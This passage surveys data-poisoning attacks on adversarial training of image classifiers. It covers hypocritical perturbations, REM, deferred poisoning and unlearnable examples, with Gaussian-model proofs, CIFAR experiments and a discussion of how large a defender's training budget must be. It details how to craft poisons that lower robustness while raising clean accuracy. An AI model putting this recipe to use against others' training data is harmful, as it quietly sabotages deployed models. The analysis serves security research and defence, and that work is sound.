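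If ε were 1/2 or more, the strong feature would disappear too, and the victim would learn nothing. The entangled features attack probably makes features of moderate strength disappear in the same way.

The second theorem concerns the rise. The poisoned means are 1 + ε and η + ε, and adversarial training subtracts ε from each:

S_ε(1 + ε) = 1 and S_ε(η + ε) = η

These are the original means, so the poison exactly cancels the effect of adversarial training for any positive ε. The victim ends up with the natural classifier, the one that standard training on clean data would have given.

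Tao and colleagues' proof for this case contains a slip. To show that every weight must be positive, they replace a negative weight with a positive one but keep the worst-case perturbation for the negative weight. The shrinkage rule confirms that their conclusion is still correct.

The poison in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that raised the weak means from η to 3η was a hypocritical perturbation. In the example with 5,000 weak features, adversarial training brought clean accuracy back to 89%. But against an attack of radius 0.02, that classifier is right 65% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 84% of the time. *Better Safe Than Sorry* missed the damage because it judged the defence by clean accuracy.

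### A worked example

Let η = 0.1, σ = 1/3 and d = 300, and let the poison budget, the training budget and the test-time attack radius all be 0.2. The next table shows the results of adversarial training on three versions of the training data. Each pair of means gives the strong feature first, and accuracies are in per cent.

| Training data | Means | Means after shrinking by 0.2 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
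|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0 | 99.87 | 99.18 |
| Shifted against the label | 0.8 and −0.1 | 0.6 and 0 | 99.87 | 99.18 |
| Shifted towards the label | 1.2 and 0.3 | 1 and 0.1 | over 99.99 | 0.05 |

The first two rows lead to the robust classifier. It has a weight of 1 on the strong feature and no other weights, so

clean accuracy = Φ( 1 / (1/3) ) = Φ(3) = 99.87%

robust accuracy = Φ( (1 − 0.2) / (1/3) ) = Φ(2.4) = 99.18%

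The third row leads to the natural classifier, with a weight of 1 on the strong feature and 0.1 on each of the 300 weak ones. The three quantities in the formulas are

w·μ = 1 + 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4

‖w‖₂ = √(1 + 300 × 0.1²) = √4 = 2

‖w‖₁ = 1 + 300 × 0.1 = 31

which give

clean accuracy = Φ( 4 / (2/3) ) = Φ(6)

robust accuracy = Φ( (4 − 0.2 × 31) / (2/3) ) = Φ(−3.3) = 0.05%

Φ(6) corresponds to about one error in a billion. Tao and colleagues let the attacker move only the weak features, so their figure for robust accuracy, Φ(−3) or 0.13%, is an upper bound. Even at that bound, the classifier does far worse than guessing. Against an attack of half the size, its robust accuracy is still Φ(1.35), or 91%. Tao and colleagues took the natural classifier's slight robustness as a hint that slightly robust networks might make good crafting models for images.

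The containment argument does not extend to test-time attacks, as the weak features show. Their poisoned mean is 0.3, so the victim's search during training at radius 0.2 can lower it only to 0.1, its value on clean data. The test-time attacker starts from 0.1 and can lower it to −0.1, where the feature points to the wrong class. Tao and colleagues prove that the victim would have to train at ε + η, or 0.3 here, to remove the weak features, and that 2ε is enough for any data and any poison of size ε.

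Ordinary validation would not reveal the problem. The victim's classifier has higher clean accuracy than the robust classifier. Its robust accuracy on held-out poisoned data would also be nearly perfect, again Φ(6), because the attack at 0.2 only moves the poisoned means back to their clean values. The victim would see the failure only by attacking the classifier on clean test data.

The two poisons have the opposite effects under standard training. Shifting the data against the label is harmless under adversarial training, but standard training on that data gives weights of 0.8 and −0.1, and clean accuracy falls to 0.03%. Shifting the data towards the label defeats adversarial training, but standard training then gives weights of 1.2 and 0.3, and clean accuracy stays above 99.99%.

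The damage also depends on having many weak features. With 30 instead of 300, the same poison would leave robust accuracy at 91%, and with 100, at 34%. The example uses 300 because Tao and colleagues guarantee a robust accuracy below 1% once d reaches 3/η², which is 300 when η is 0.1.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Tao and colleagues consider only linear classifiers and say that going beyond them is difficult. In this Gaussian model, the restriction does not exclude any better classifier, because Bhagoji (2019) proves in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that linear classifiers are optimal for Gaussian data under attacks of this kind. Dan and colleagues restate the result in a simpler form.

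Against any classifier, linear or not, an attacker with radius b can shift each feature's mean towards zero by b, or all the way to zero if it is closer than that, which gives the attacked data means S_b(mᵢ). No classifier can be more accurate on this data than the linear one that uses those means as weights. Its accuracy there is therefore a ceiling on robust accuracy for all classifiers, and the linear classifier reaches it. So even a victim with a more flexible model would have no reason to choose anything but the natural classifier on the hypocritical data. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends the proof to classes of unequal size.

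For linear classifiers, the second theorem does not need Gaussian data either, or an unlimited supply of it. Take any training set with two classes and any loss that falls as the score for the correct class rises. Let the natural classifier be the linear one with the lowest loss on the clean training images, and use it as the crafting model. For any linear classifier w,

adversarial loss of w on the poisoned data ≥ standard loss of w on the clean data ≥ standard loss of the natural classifier on the clean data

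The first inequality is the containment argument, since the victim's search can always undo the poison. The second holds because the natural classifier has the lowest loss on the clean data. For the natural classifier, both inequalities become equalities, because the poison raises its score for the true class as far as the budget allows and the worst attack of the same size lowers it by the same amount. The natural classifier therefore has the lowest adversarial loss on the poisoned data, and adversarial training will produce it or another classifier with the same loss.

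In this derivation, the bound from the containment argument, which was supposed to protect the victim, is exactly tight for the natural classifier. Minimizing the adversarial loss on poisoned data therefore amounts to minimizing the standard loss on clean data, which helps clean accuracy but not robustness. Determining how brittle the resulting classifier is still requires the Gaussian assumption, because some data sets have natural classifiers that are fairly robust.

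When the data is more complicated, the exact cancellation depends on the classifier being linear. A linear classifier has the same most damaging direction at every point, so the attack on a poisoned example reverses the poison. For a deep network, that direction changes from one image to the next and from one point in the ball to another. The worst point near a poisoned image usually isn't the clean image, so an ordinary brittle network can have a high adversarial loss on the poisoned data, and adversarial training is not guaranteed to settle on it. The Gaussian model gives a reason to expect hypocritical perturbations to increase a network's reliance on non-robust features, but the size of the increase has to be measured by experiment.

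The simple subtraction of ε from each mean is specific to the two-class problem. Dobriban and colleagues studied three Gaussian classes whose means lie on a line, with classifiers that divide the line into three intervals. The best robust classifier of this type either ignores the middle class or shrinks the means by twice the budget, and a small change in the class sizes can make it switch between the two.

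Sampling error matters less in the example. An average over 1,000 examples estimates each mean to within about 0.01, while the weak means lie 0.1 above the cut-off of 0.2 on the hypocritical data and 0.1 below it on the clean data. Adversarial training would therefore keep the weak features on the hypocritical data and drop them on the clean data, much as it does with unlimited data. The gap between training and test performance is much larger for deep networks, and the Gaussian model does not explain it.

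The assumption that the poisoner controls the entire training set is more important. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* considers an attacker who modifies only a tiny fraction of the data, and the Gaussian model suggests that a hypocritical poison would achieve little in that position. The calculation is easiest for a linear loss, which falls in proportion to the score for the correct class. Dobriban and colleagues show that adversarial training with this loss, with the length of the weight vector limited, applies soft thresholding to the average of the training data, whatever its distribution. If the poisoner shifts a randomly chosen share q of the examples by ε, the averages rise by only qε, and the weak features survive only if

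η + qε > ε, or q > 1 − η/ε

In the example, the poisoner has to perturb more than half of the data to have any effect. At 60%, the victim's robust accuracy would be 66%, and at 80% it would be 1.4%. The threshold of one half may not apply to neural networks, because other losses may respond differently to a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

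## Hypocritical perturbations on image datasets

In the Gaussian model, a hypocritical poison cancels adversarial training completely. A deep network has no single most damaging direction, so the cancellation can be only partial. Tao and colleagues measured this partial cancellation on photographs, giving the poisoner, the victim and the test-time attacker the same budget of 8/255.

### Making the noise

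To make the crafting model, the poisoner adversarially trains a ResNet-18 on the clean images at a radius of 2/255, which takes only ten epochs. The poisoner then freezes the model and runs 100 steps of loss-lowering PGD on every training image, with a step size of 0.8/255, clipping the result to the poison budget. The perturbations make the crafting model more confident in each image's correct label.

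Tao and colleagues compared crafting models trained at several radii. Noise from the model trained at 2/255, a quarter of the poison budget, lowered the victim's robust accuracy the most. Training length mattered less, and anything from 10 to 80 passes worked well. The hint they took from the Gaussian model is only an analogy and doesn't explain why 2/255 should beat both zero and 8/255.

Part of the explanation is probably which features the noise strengthens. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 on clean images, in steps of 1/255. The poison raises it to 13, and the victim's search during training brings it back to 5, so the network keeps using it. At test time an attacker starts from 5 and can push it to −3, where it points to the wrong class. Strengthening a feature that already has a strength of 12 doesn't cause this harm, because the victim would have learned it from clean data too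 and no attack of 8/255 can reverse it. The poison therefore does its harm through features weaker than 8. A crafting model trained at 8/255 has largely discarded those, so noise that lowers its loss mostly strengthens features that are safe for the victim to use. A crafting model trained at 2/255 still relies on the features between 2 and 8.

By this reasoning, a standard network should work at least as well for crafting, since it uses weak features of every strength. But its loss responds most to extremely brittle patterns, and PGD may use the budget on those and do little for the sturdier ones, though this is a guess. There is better evidence that some robustness in the crafting model matters. Ordinary error-minimizing noise lowers the same loss within the same budget, but its crafting model has no adversarial training, and the noise does not change the victim's robust accuracy.

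Fowl and colleagues had also tried crafting poisons with adversarially trained models, but the poisons were ineffective. Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to noise that raised the loss on the true label instead of lowering it.

### Results with equal budgets

The victim is a new ResNet-18, trained adversarially for 100 passes with ten PGD steps per update. Tao and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and averaged the results over three runs. They measured robust accuracy with several attacks. The most reliable is AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, because a single attack may fail for technical reasons and make a model look more robust than it is. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

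| Training data | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| Poison of Ji Feng and colleagues (2019) | 81.25 | 48.25 | 44.79 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 83.67 | 50.74 | 47.25 |
| NTGA | 82.99 | 49.17 | 45.36 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 77.35 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical perturbation | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |

None of the four earlier poisons lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 2.2 points. The hypocritical perturbation lowers it by 11.6 points and raises clean accuracy by 5.9. The standard deviations between runs are about one point or less, so chance cannot explain either change. AutoAttack turns 43% of the clean-trained model's correct predictions into errors, and 60% of the poisoned model's.

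This is far from the collapse in the Gaussian example, where robust accuracy fell to nearly zero. In Wang and colleagues' work on inducing noise, halving the training budget from 8/255 to 4/255 on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 5.0 points and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, measured with 20 steps of PGD, by 10.7. The hypocritical poison raises clean accuracy by 5.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 13.0. It therefore seems to cancel somewhat more than half of the victim's training budget on CIFAR-10, whereas in the linear model it cancels all of it.

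Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other data sets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also used the same crafting model to make loss-raising noise, to test whether the direction of the noise matters with everything else equal. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent.

| Data set | Clean data | Loss-raising noise | Hypocritical perturbation |
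|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.95 / 50.50 | 87.50 / 42.48 | 96.06 / 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 / 24.30 | 52.14 / 22.71 | 62.22 / 18.74 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 / 18.54 | 49.52 / 16.83 | 55.92 / 12.53 |

On all four data sets, the hypocritical noise raises clean accuracy and removes between 23% and 32% of the robust accuracy the victim would otherwise have. The loss-raising noise does much less harm to robustness, as the theory predicts, though on SVHN it still lowers the victim's robust accuracy by eight points. The theorem that such noise is harmless therefore holds only roughly for real images. The hypocritical noise also works on victims with other architectures.

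To check whether the poisoned network relies more on non-robust features, Tao and colleagues repeated the mislabelled-data test of Ilyas and colleagues, using the poisoned network to make the perturbations. A new classifier trained on the resulting images scored 56.77% on ordinary test images, compared with 27.46% when the perturbations came from the network trained on clean data. Small perturbations made with the poisoned network thus carry much more usable information about the classes, which fits the proposed mechanism. The test shows that the poisoned network uses non-robust features, but it does not separate the poison's effect from that of weaker adversarial training, because a network adversarially trained on clean data at a smaller radius might give a similar result.

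### Why the damage looks like progress

A practitioner who trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and checked only clean accuracy would see 88%, instead of the 82% that unpoisoned data would give. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so they would naturally conclude that the training had gone unusually well. Tao and colleagues point out that this makes the attack more insidious, since people are more likely to deploy a model with higher accuracy.

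As in the Gaussian model, testing robustness on images held out from the poisoned collection might not help, because those images are poisoned too.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* measures how poisoning affects the robust generalization gap, the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on new images from the same source. Practitioners watch this gap because adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, which usually makes it large. The paper poisons both the training and test sets, to imitate a source that is poisoned throughout, and adversarially trains the victim at 4/255. On CIFAR-100, as the budget of the hypocritical poison grew, robust test accuracy fell and the gap on the poisoned data narrowed. Ordinary error-minimizing noise and REM also narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10. A practitioner using a validation set from the same source would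 therefore see what looked like less overfitting.

### Robust error-minimizing noise as a stability attack

REM was originally evaluated only on clean accuracy. Tao and colleagues noticed that it resembles their own method, since both use an adversarially trained model to craft noise that lowers the loss on the true label. They ran the released REM code with its default settings and tested the result at a training budget of 8/255. For a fair comparison, they added REM's averaging over random transformations to the hypocritical noise, which lowered the victim's AutoAttack accuracy from 35.44% to 32.79%. Accuracies in the table are in per cent.

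| Measure | REM | Hypocritical perturbation with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.63 | 87.60 |
| One-step attack | 42.86 | 45.00 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 35.40 | 34.89 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 35.11 | 34.27 |
| PGD with a margin-based loss | 35.24 | 36.28 |
| AutoAttack | 33.09 | 32.79 |
| Minutes to poison CIFAR-10 | 1,350.5 | 35.8 |

Hypocritical perturbations and REM are best described as equally strong. Tao and colleagues conclude from the AutoAttack figures that their method is reliably more effective, but the difference is 0.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.37 over three runs, and REM does more damage under two of the other attacks.

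Hypocritical noise takes about a thirty-eighth as long to produce as REM noise, mostly because its crafting model trains in 18.5 minutes, while REM's, with its nested loops, takes 1,252.4 minutes. At equal budgets on CIFAR-10, the extra computation does not measurably help a poisoner who wants only to reduce robustness.

*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* independently tests REM on two data sets at several training budgets. The REM noise has a budget of 8/255 and a simulated training budget of 4/255. The table also includes the paper's own poison, a visible sticker of any colours that covers 3% of each image, in the corner. The entries are clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, both in per cent. Robust accuracy is measured with ten steps of PGD at the victim's own training budget.

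| Data set | Training budget | Clean data | REM | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 88.78 / 67.22 | 51.42 / 31.93 | 70.30 / 50.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 81.45 / 50.47 | 83.68 / 37.92 | 63.69 / 38.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 64.43 / 39.20 | 40.68 / 22.30 | 39.69 / 25.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 56.36 / 27.95 | 56.74 / 26.55 | 51.11 / 25.82 |

On CIFAR-10 at equal budgets, robust accuracy falls by 12.6 points and clean accuracy rises by 2.2, which agrees well with the result of Tao and colleagues. The drop in robust accuracy may be slightly smaller than theirs because these figures are the best the victim reached at any point in training, judged on clean test images. A real victim has no clean test images to judge by, and Tao and colleagues chose the stopping point with images held out from the training set. The stopping point matters because networks trained on these poisons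 can overfit badly towards the end of training, and measuring accuracy then makes a poison look stronger than it would be against a careful victim.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, REM lowers robust accuracy by only 1.4 points at equal budgets, whereas the hypocritical perturbation lowered it by 6.9 points in Tao and colleagues' experiment, measured with 20 steps of PGD. Tao and colleagues compared the two methods only on CIFAR-10, so these figures come from different teams and recipes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that REM is the weaker stability attack when there are many classes.

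The sticker and REM both leave CIFAR-10 victims with about 38% robust accuracy at 8/255, but for different reasons. With the sticker, the model classifies fewer clean images correctly, but it still gets about 60% of those right under attack, nearly the same share as a model trained on clean data. With REM, that share is only about 45%. Clean accuracy is therefore needed alongside robust accuracy to tell whether a poison has made a model less stable.

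### How one noise can have two effects

On CIFAR-10, the same REM images lower clean accuracy by 37 points when the victim model is trained at 4/255. When it is trained at 8/255, they raise clean accuracy by two points and reduce only robustness. Since the poison is the same, the difference must come from the ratio between the poisoning and training budgets.

The Gaussian model suggests a reason. A pattern unrelated to the class has a mean of zero on clean data. A poison with a budget of p can raise this mean to p in the direction of the label, and adversarial training with a budget of b then subtracts b. If p is larger than b, a positive mean of p − b remains, and the classifier gives weight to a pattern that is missing from the test images. Enough such patterns outweigh the real features, and clean accuracy falls. If the budgets are equal, the means of the artificial patterns drop to zero,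 and the classifier gives them no weight. Weak but real features return to their clean values, as in the worked example, and keep their weight. The classifier then uses only real features, including the brittle ones, which helps clean accuracy but hurts robustness.

Hypocritical noise has a similar but weaker effect. Under standard training, where the poison budget exceeds a training budget of zero, it lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.23% to 75.92%, while error-minimizing noise lowered it to 22.72%. The hypocritical crafting model learned from clean images, so its noise mostly strengthens features that those images contain. The crafting models for error-minimizing noise train on the noise itself and can come to rely on patterns that no clean image has. The 18-point drop from hypocritical noise is still larger than the Gaussian model predicts, because in that model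 the same shift does not reduce clean accuracy.

This is awkward for a data owner who uses REM to deter scraping, because a scraper who happens to train at a radius equal to the poison budget gets a more accurate model from the protected images than from the originals. The protection then works only against someone who needs robustness. The same effect helps a saboteur, because one release of poisoned data causes some kind of damage at either training budget.

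### Later attacks on robust accuracy

Few later studies pursue this aim. The two retests described above support parts of the original finding, but neither repeats the central experiment, which used hypocritical noise with equal budgets. REM's result on CIFAR-10 comes closest to an independent confirmation. The CIFAR-100 runs with hypocritical noise used a training budget of 4/255.

The most relevant newer attack comes from He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*. They present the aim as new, although Tao and colleagues had defined stability attacks two years earlier. Their poison targets standard training, and its budget is only 3/255. It is meant to give the victim a model whose loss is low at each image but rises steeply around it. The poisoner alternates between training a crafting model on clean and poisoned images together and updating the noise to solve

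min over ‖p‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + p; θ), y) − ‖H‖²

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the colour values, and ‖H‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A large value means that the loss curves sharply, so a small change to the image can raise the loss a lot. Computing the full matrix takes about eight seconds for one small image, so He and colleagues multiply it by a single vector and use the length of the result, which takes about 0.008 seconds. Poisoning CIFAR-10 takes about four hours.

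After standard training on the poisoned images, a ResNet-18 reached 76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81% when trained on clean data, and its accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 65% to 32%. The attack was evidently mild, since standard models have no accuracy left under PGD at 8/255. The poisoned network was also less accurate on images with Gaussian noise, scoring 41% compared with the clean model's 60%. The poison would be harder to overlook on VGG-16, which lost 14 points of clean accuracy.

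He and colleagues also tried adversarial training as a defence. They measured robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model, relative to the size of the image. For VGG-16 under a one-step attack, this was 0.58% after standard training on poisoned data and 0.71% after adversarial training on the same data. They compared these figures with 1.86% for a model given standard training on clean data. The right baseline would be a model adversarially trained on clean data, which should score higher still, so the comparison, if anything, understates the gap.

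Yet such a small gain may mean that the adversarial training was too weak to be a fair test. With a poison budget of 3/255, a victim who trains at 8/255 searches every point within 5/255 of each clean image. If that training succeeds, the model should be robust around its training images whatever the poison. He and colleagues got 1.72% from their own defence, which penalizes curvature directly, and this also suggests that the damage is easy to undo. Their attack is good evidence that small poisons can make standard models more brittle, but weak evidence about adversarially trained models.

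Results may be scarce partly because of what researchers measure. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) observes that research on adversarial training against poisons mostly treats it as a defence against backdoors and mislabelled data, and judges it by test accuracy. By that measure, a hypocritical perturbation at equal budgets improves the victim's model.

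## How large the training budget must be

A victim who adversarially trains on data containing hypocritical perturbations, with a training budget equal to the poison budget, gets a model that is accurate but easy to fool. A larger training budget can help because training then also includes the points that a test-time attacker can reach from the clean image.

### Twice the poison budget covers every test-time attack

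Let x be a clean image, p the poison and δ the perturbation of a test-time attacker, with p and δ each no larger than ε. Then

x + δ = (x + p) + (δ − p), where ‖δ − p‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + ‖p‖ ≤ 2ε

Every point the attacker can reach therefore lies within 2ε of the poisoned image, and

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ≤ max over ‖δ′‖ ≤ 2ε of L(f(x + p + δ′; θ), y)

Tao and colleagues prove this for any data and any poison of size ε. The same two-line proof holds when the poisoner and the test-time attacker have different budgets. To cover test-time attacks of radius r, the victim needs a training budget of ε + r. Setting r = 0 recovers the original containment argument.

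According to the theorem, a budget of 2ε is sufficient to ensure robustness, but the proof gives only an upper bound, as does the containment argument at equal budgets. The model is robust at ε around the clean training images if training reaches a low adversarial loss at 2ε, and the proof does not guarantee that it will.

A poisoner can also make a low loss harder to reach. Suppose a feature has the value +20 for cats and −20 for dogs, in units of 1/255. A network trained at 16/255 on clean data can use this feature, because the worst perturbation still leaves +4 and −4. A poison of 8/255 that moves each image towards the other class, as entangled features do, reduces the values to +12 and −12. Perturbations of 16/255 during training can then push the cats to −4 and the dogs to +4, so the network can no longer use a feature that no attack of 8/255 could have reversed. The larger budget covers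 the test-time attack, but it leaves the network less of the image to use.

### The exact threshold in the Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, the victim can manage with less than 2ε. The hypocritical poison raises the weak means to η + ε, and adversarial training at a budget of b shrinks them by b, so the weak features disappear exactly when

b ≥ ε + η

Tao and colleagues prove in their third theorem that a training budget of ε + η gives the victim the robust classifier, which uses only the strong feature, and that at any smaller budget the classifier still gives weight to every weak feature.

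The earlier example had η = 0.1, σ = 1/3, 300 weak features, and a poison budget and test-time radius of 0.2, so the threshold is 0.3. The next table shows how the victim's classifier changes as the training budget grows, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training budget | Means after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 and 0.1 | over 99.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 and 0.05 | over 99.99 | 4.2 |
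| 0.28 | 0.92 and 0.02 | over 99.99 | 66.1 |
| 0.29 | 0.91 and 0.01 | over 99.99 | 91.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 and 0 | 99.87 | 99.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 and 0 | 99.87 | 99.18 |

At 0.25, for instance, the weights are 0.95 on the strong feature and 0.05 on each weak one, so

robust accuracy = Φ( (2.45 − 0.2 × 15.95) / (1.286/3) ) = Φ(−1.73) = 4.2%

Raising the training budget from 0.2 to 0.25 recovers almost no robust accuracy, because the 300 weak features still have weights of 0.05 each, which add up to 15, against 0.95 for the strong feature. Between 0.25 and 0.28, robust accuracy rises by 62 points. The budget needs to reach the threshold of 0.3 only to remove the weak features completely. A victim who stops at 0.29 still uses all 300 but has a robust accuracy of 92%.

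Raising the training budget above 0.3 does not change the classifier here until the budget reaches 1.2, when the strong feature disappears too. This happens because the model has features of only two strengths. Photographs presumably have useful features of every strength in between, so each increase in the budget would discard some of them.

The model also shows that no budget below 2ε is safe for all data. For any budget b between ε and 2ε, the weak features can have a strength η between b − ε and ε. A test-time attack of size ε can reverse these features, since η is less than ε. The poison raises their strength to η + ε, which is more than b, so the classifier still relies on them after training with budget b. Each one then lowers the classifier's score under attack by a fixed amount, and with enough of them robust accuracy falls towards zero. A victim who knows nothing about the data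 therefore needs a budget of 2ε, but one who knows that the harmful features are weak can use less.

### Larger budgets on poisoned images

Tao and colleagues searched for the best training budget between 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 images carrying a hypocritical poison of 8/255. They used ordinary adversarial training with PGD and two variants, TRADES and MART. MART puts extra weight on examples the network gets wrong. The table shows each method at its best budget, with accuracies in per cent.

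| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 14/255 | 80.00 | 52.92 | 48.63 |
| TRADES | 12/255 | 79.63 | 51.77 | 47.83 |
| MART | 14/255 | 77.29 | 53.82 | 47.67 |

PGD training on the poisoned images at 8/255 gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.44%, so the larger budget recovers 13 points. The best training budgets are 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison budget ε, between ε, which fails, and the 2ε that the general theorem requires. The three methods perform about equally well. PGD training leads MART by one point under AutoAttack, but its standard deviation over three runs is 0.93, and MART leads under the weaker PGD attack.

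The 48.63% recovered by training on poisoned data at 14/255 is slightly higher than the 46.99% from training on clean data at 8/255. Because the budgets differ, this does not show that the defence removed the poison's whole effect. A fair comparison would also train on clean images at 14/255, but the paper's tables report clean-data training only at 8/255.

In Wang and colleagues' baselines for inducing noise, robust accuracy at 8/255 on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 hardly changed when they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255. The missing baseline at 14/255 is therefore probably within a few points of the 52.92% measured on poisoned data, so the larger budget does seem to restore nearly all of the robustness.

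Judged by clean accuracy, however, the poison still seems to cancel about 5/255 of the training budget, and the defence works because enough of the budget is left. Wang and colleagues' clean accuracy fell from 85.14% to 67.94% over the same range, which suggests about 72% at 14/255. Training at 14/255 on the poisoned images gave 80%, only two points below the 82.17% that Tao and colleagues measured after training on clean data at 8/255. Training on clean images would give about 80% at 9/255. This is a rough estimate, because the two teams' recipes differ.

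Tao and colleagues compared the budgets by robust accuracy on clean test images, which a real victim does not have. A victim who used held-out images from the poisoned collection instead could choose the wrong budget. In the Gaussian example, the fragile classifier from training at 0.2 has a robust accuracy of over 99.99% on poisoned data, while the robust classifier from training at 0.3 has 99.87%, so the victim would choose the fragile one. A few hundred clean images from a trusted source would probably be enough to avoid this mistake, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 differs by about 13 points between the budgets.

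### When a poison can survive a given budget

A different threshold applies to a victim who cares only about clean accuracy. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) ask how much larger than the training budget the poison budget must be to guarantee that some poison survives adversarial training. Their "adversarial training set" consists of every poisoned image and all the points within the training budget of it. If a single linear classifier classifies all these points correctly, the victim's search cannot find a point that breaks the poison's pattern, and a network can reach a low adversarial loss without learning anything about the images themselves.

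Their first criterion is a ratio. Let t be the training budget, d the number of colour values in an image, N the number of images and C the number of classes. If

exp(−dt²/8) + exp(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC)

then some poison with a budget of at most 4t makes the adversarial training set linearly separable. The poison is simple. Every class gets a random pattern in which each colour value goes up or down by 4t, and in high dimensions such patterns are almost uncorrelated with each other and with the images.

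Zhu, Yu and Gao use this to explain why training at 2/255 fails against poisons of 8/255. But for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 colour values per image, 50,000 images and ten classes, the condition on t holds only if t is at least about 48/255. At that value, the poison budget would be about 194/255, or three quarters of the colour range. The theorem gives no guarantee for budgets that leave the image recognizable, so the evidence for the case of 2/255 against 8/255 is experimental.

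The second criterion, a difference, is more useful. Suppose that random class patterns of size g already make the poisoned images linearly separable in standard training, using a classifier that scores each class by how well the image matches its pattern. Enlarging the patterns to g + t then makes the whole adversarial training set separable at a training budget of t. The margin between the correct class and any other class is the correct class's score minus the other's. Where the two patterns agree, neither the enlargement nor the victim's perturbation changes this margin. Where they disagree, the enlargement raises it by 2gt for each colour value, and the perturbation lowers it by at most the same amount. The classifier therefore does at least as well on the attacked images as it did before either change.

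On CIFAR-10, the bound in the proof would require a gap g of about 73/255, but Zhu, Yu and Gao found by experiment that a much smaller gap is enough. With random class patterns of 8/255, the matching classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 training images right. The argument applies to each image separately, so with patterns of 16/255, those 49,963 images would stay correctly classified under any change within a training budget of 8/255. This fits the finding that poisons of 16/255, only twice the training budget, seriously damage training at 8/255.

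Meeting either criterion shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the network will take it. Zhu, Yu and Gao rely on earlier evidence that networks learn linear patterns first, though their own results suggest that this does not always determine whether the network takes the shortcut. They trained victim networks on CIFAR-10 with three poisons of 8/255. One of these, region noise, splits the image into 16 regions and shifts each by a fixed amount that depends on the class. The victims were trained without data augmentation, which lowers all the scores. The entries are clean accuracies in per cent.

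| Training budget | Region noise | Error-minimizing noise | REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 19.86 | 10.09 | 25.30 |
| 2/255 | 29.57 | 10.13 | 28.50 |
| 3/255 | 50.09 | 18.64 | 33.74 |
| 4/255 | 72.13 | 69.92 | 46.01 |
| 6/255 | 77.03 | 76.53 | 76.69 |
| 8/255 | 72.65 | 72.13 | 72.19 |
| 16/255 | 62.78 | 61.70 | 53.34 |

A linear classifier can fit 98.32% of the images with region noise of 4/255. Region noise of 8/255 is the same pattern at twice the size, so by the second criterion most of its adversarial training set at 4/255 may well be linearly separable, although nobody checked this directly. Yet the victim who trained at 4/255 reached 72%, close to the best in that column, so the network evidently learned a good deal from the images even though an easier rule was probably available.

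REM is also evidence against linear separability as an explanation of why poisons work. Linear classifiers fit 99.99% of the images with error-minimizing noise of 8/255, 78.49% of those with REM and 46.53% of clean images. Yet REM is the strongest of the three poisons at 4/255. Zhu, Yu and Gao accept that linear separability is sufficient but not necessary for a poison to work.

This weakens their third result, a lower limit on the poison budget. If the best linear classifier has a hinge loss of at least μ₁ on clean images and a regularized loss of at most μ₂ on the poisoned ones, with μ₁ greater than μ₂, then the poison must change some colour value by at least

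μ₁ / (2μ₂(C − 1))

They conclude that poisons below such a limit fail against adversarial training. But the theorem rules out only linear separability, and REM does damage even when the poisons are not linearly separable. A victim can therefore use the criteria to tell that a training budget is too small, but not to certify that it is large enough.

The table also shows that the best training budget for clean accuracy differs from the best one for robustness. Against these three poisons, clean accuracy peaks at a training budget of 6/255, below the poison budget, and then declines because larger training budgets lower clean accuracy even without poisoning. A victim who wants robustness against hypocritical noise of the same size does best at 14/255. However, 6/255 is not a safe choice for clean accuracy in general, since the later MI-UE poison still lowered it by 42 points at that budget.

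### What a larger budget costs

The main drawback of a larger training budget is lower clean accuracy. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' figures imply a loss of 17 points when the budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255, the value that the general theorem requires for a poison of 8/255. The loss grows quickly as the poison gets larger. Robustness at 8/255 against a poison of 16/255 would require a training budget of 24/255, three-quarters of the 32/255 at which Wang and colleagues' victim models lost most of their accuracy even on clean data. Tao and colleagues add that models trained with larger budgets may need more training data to generalize.

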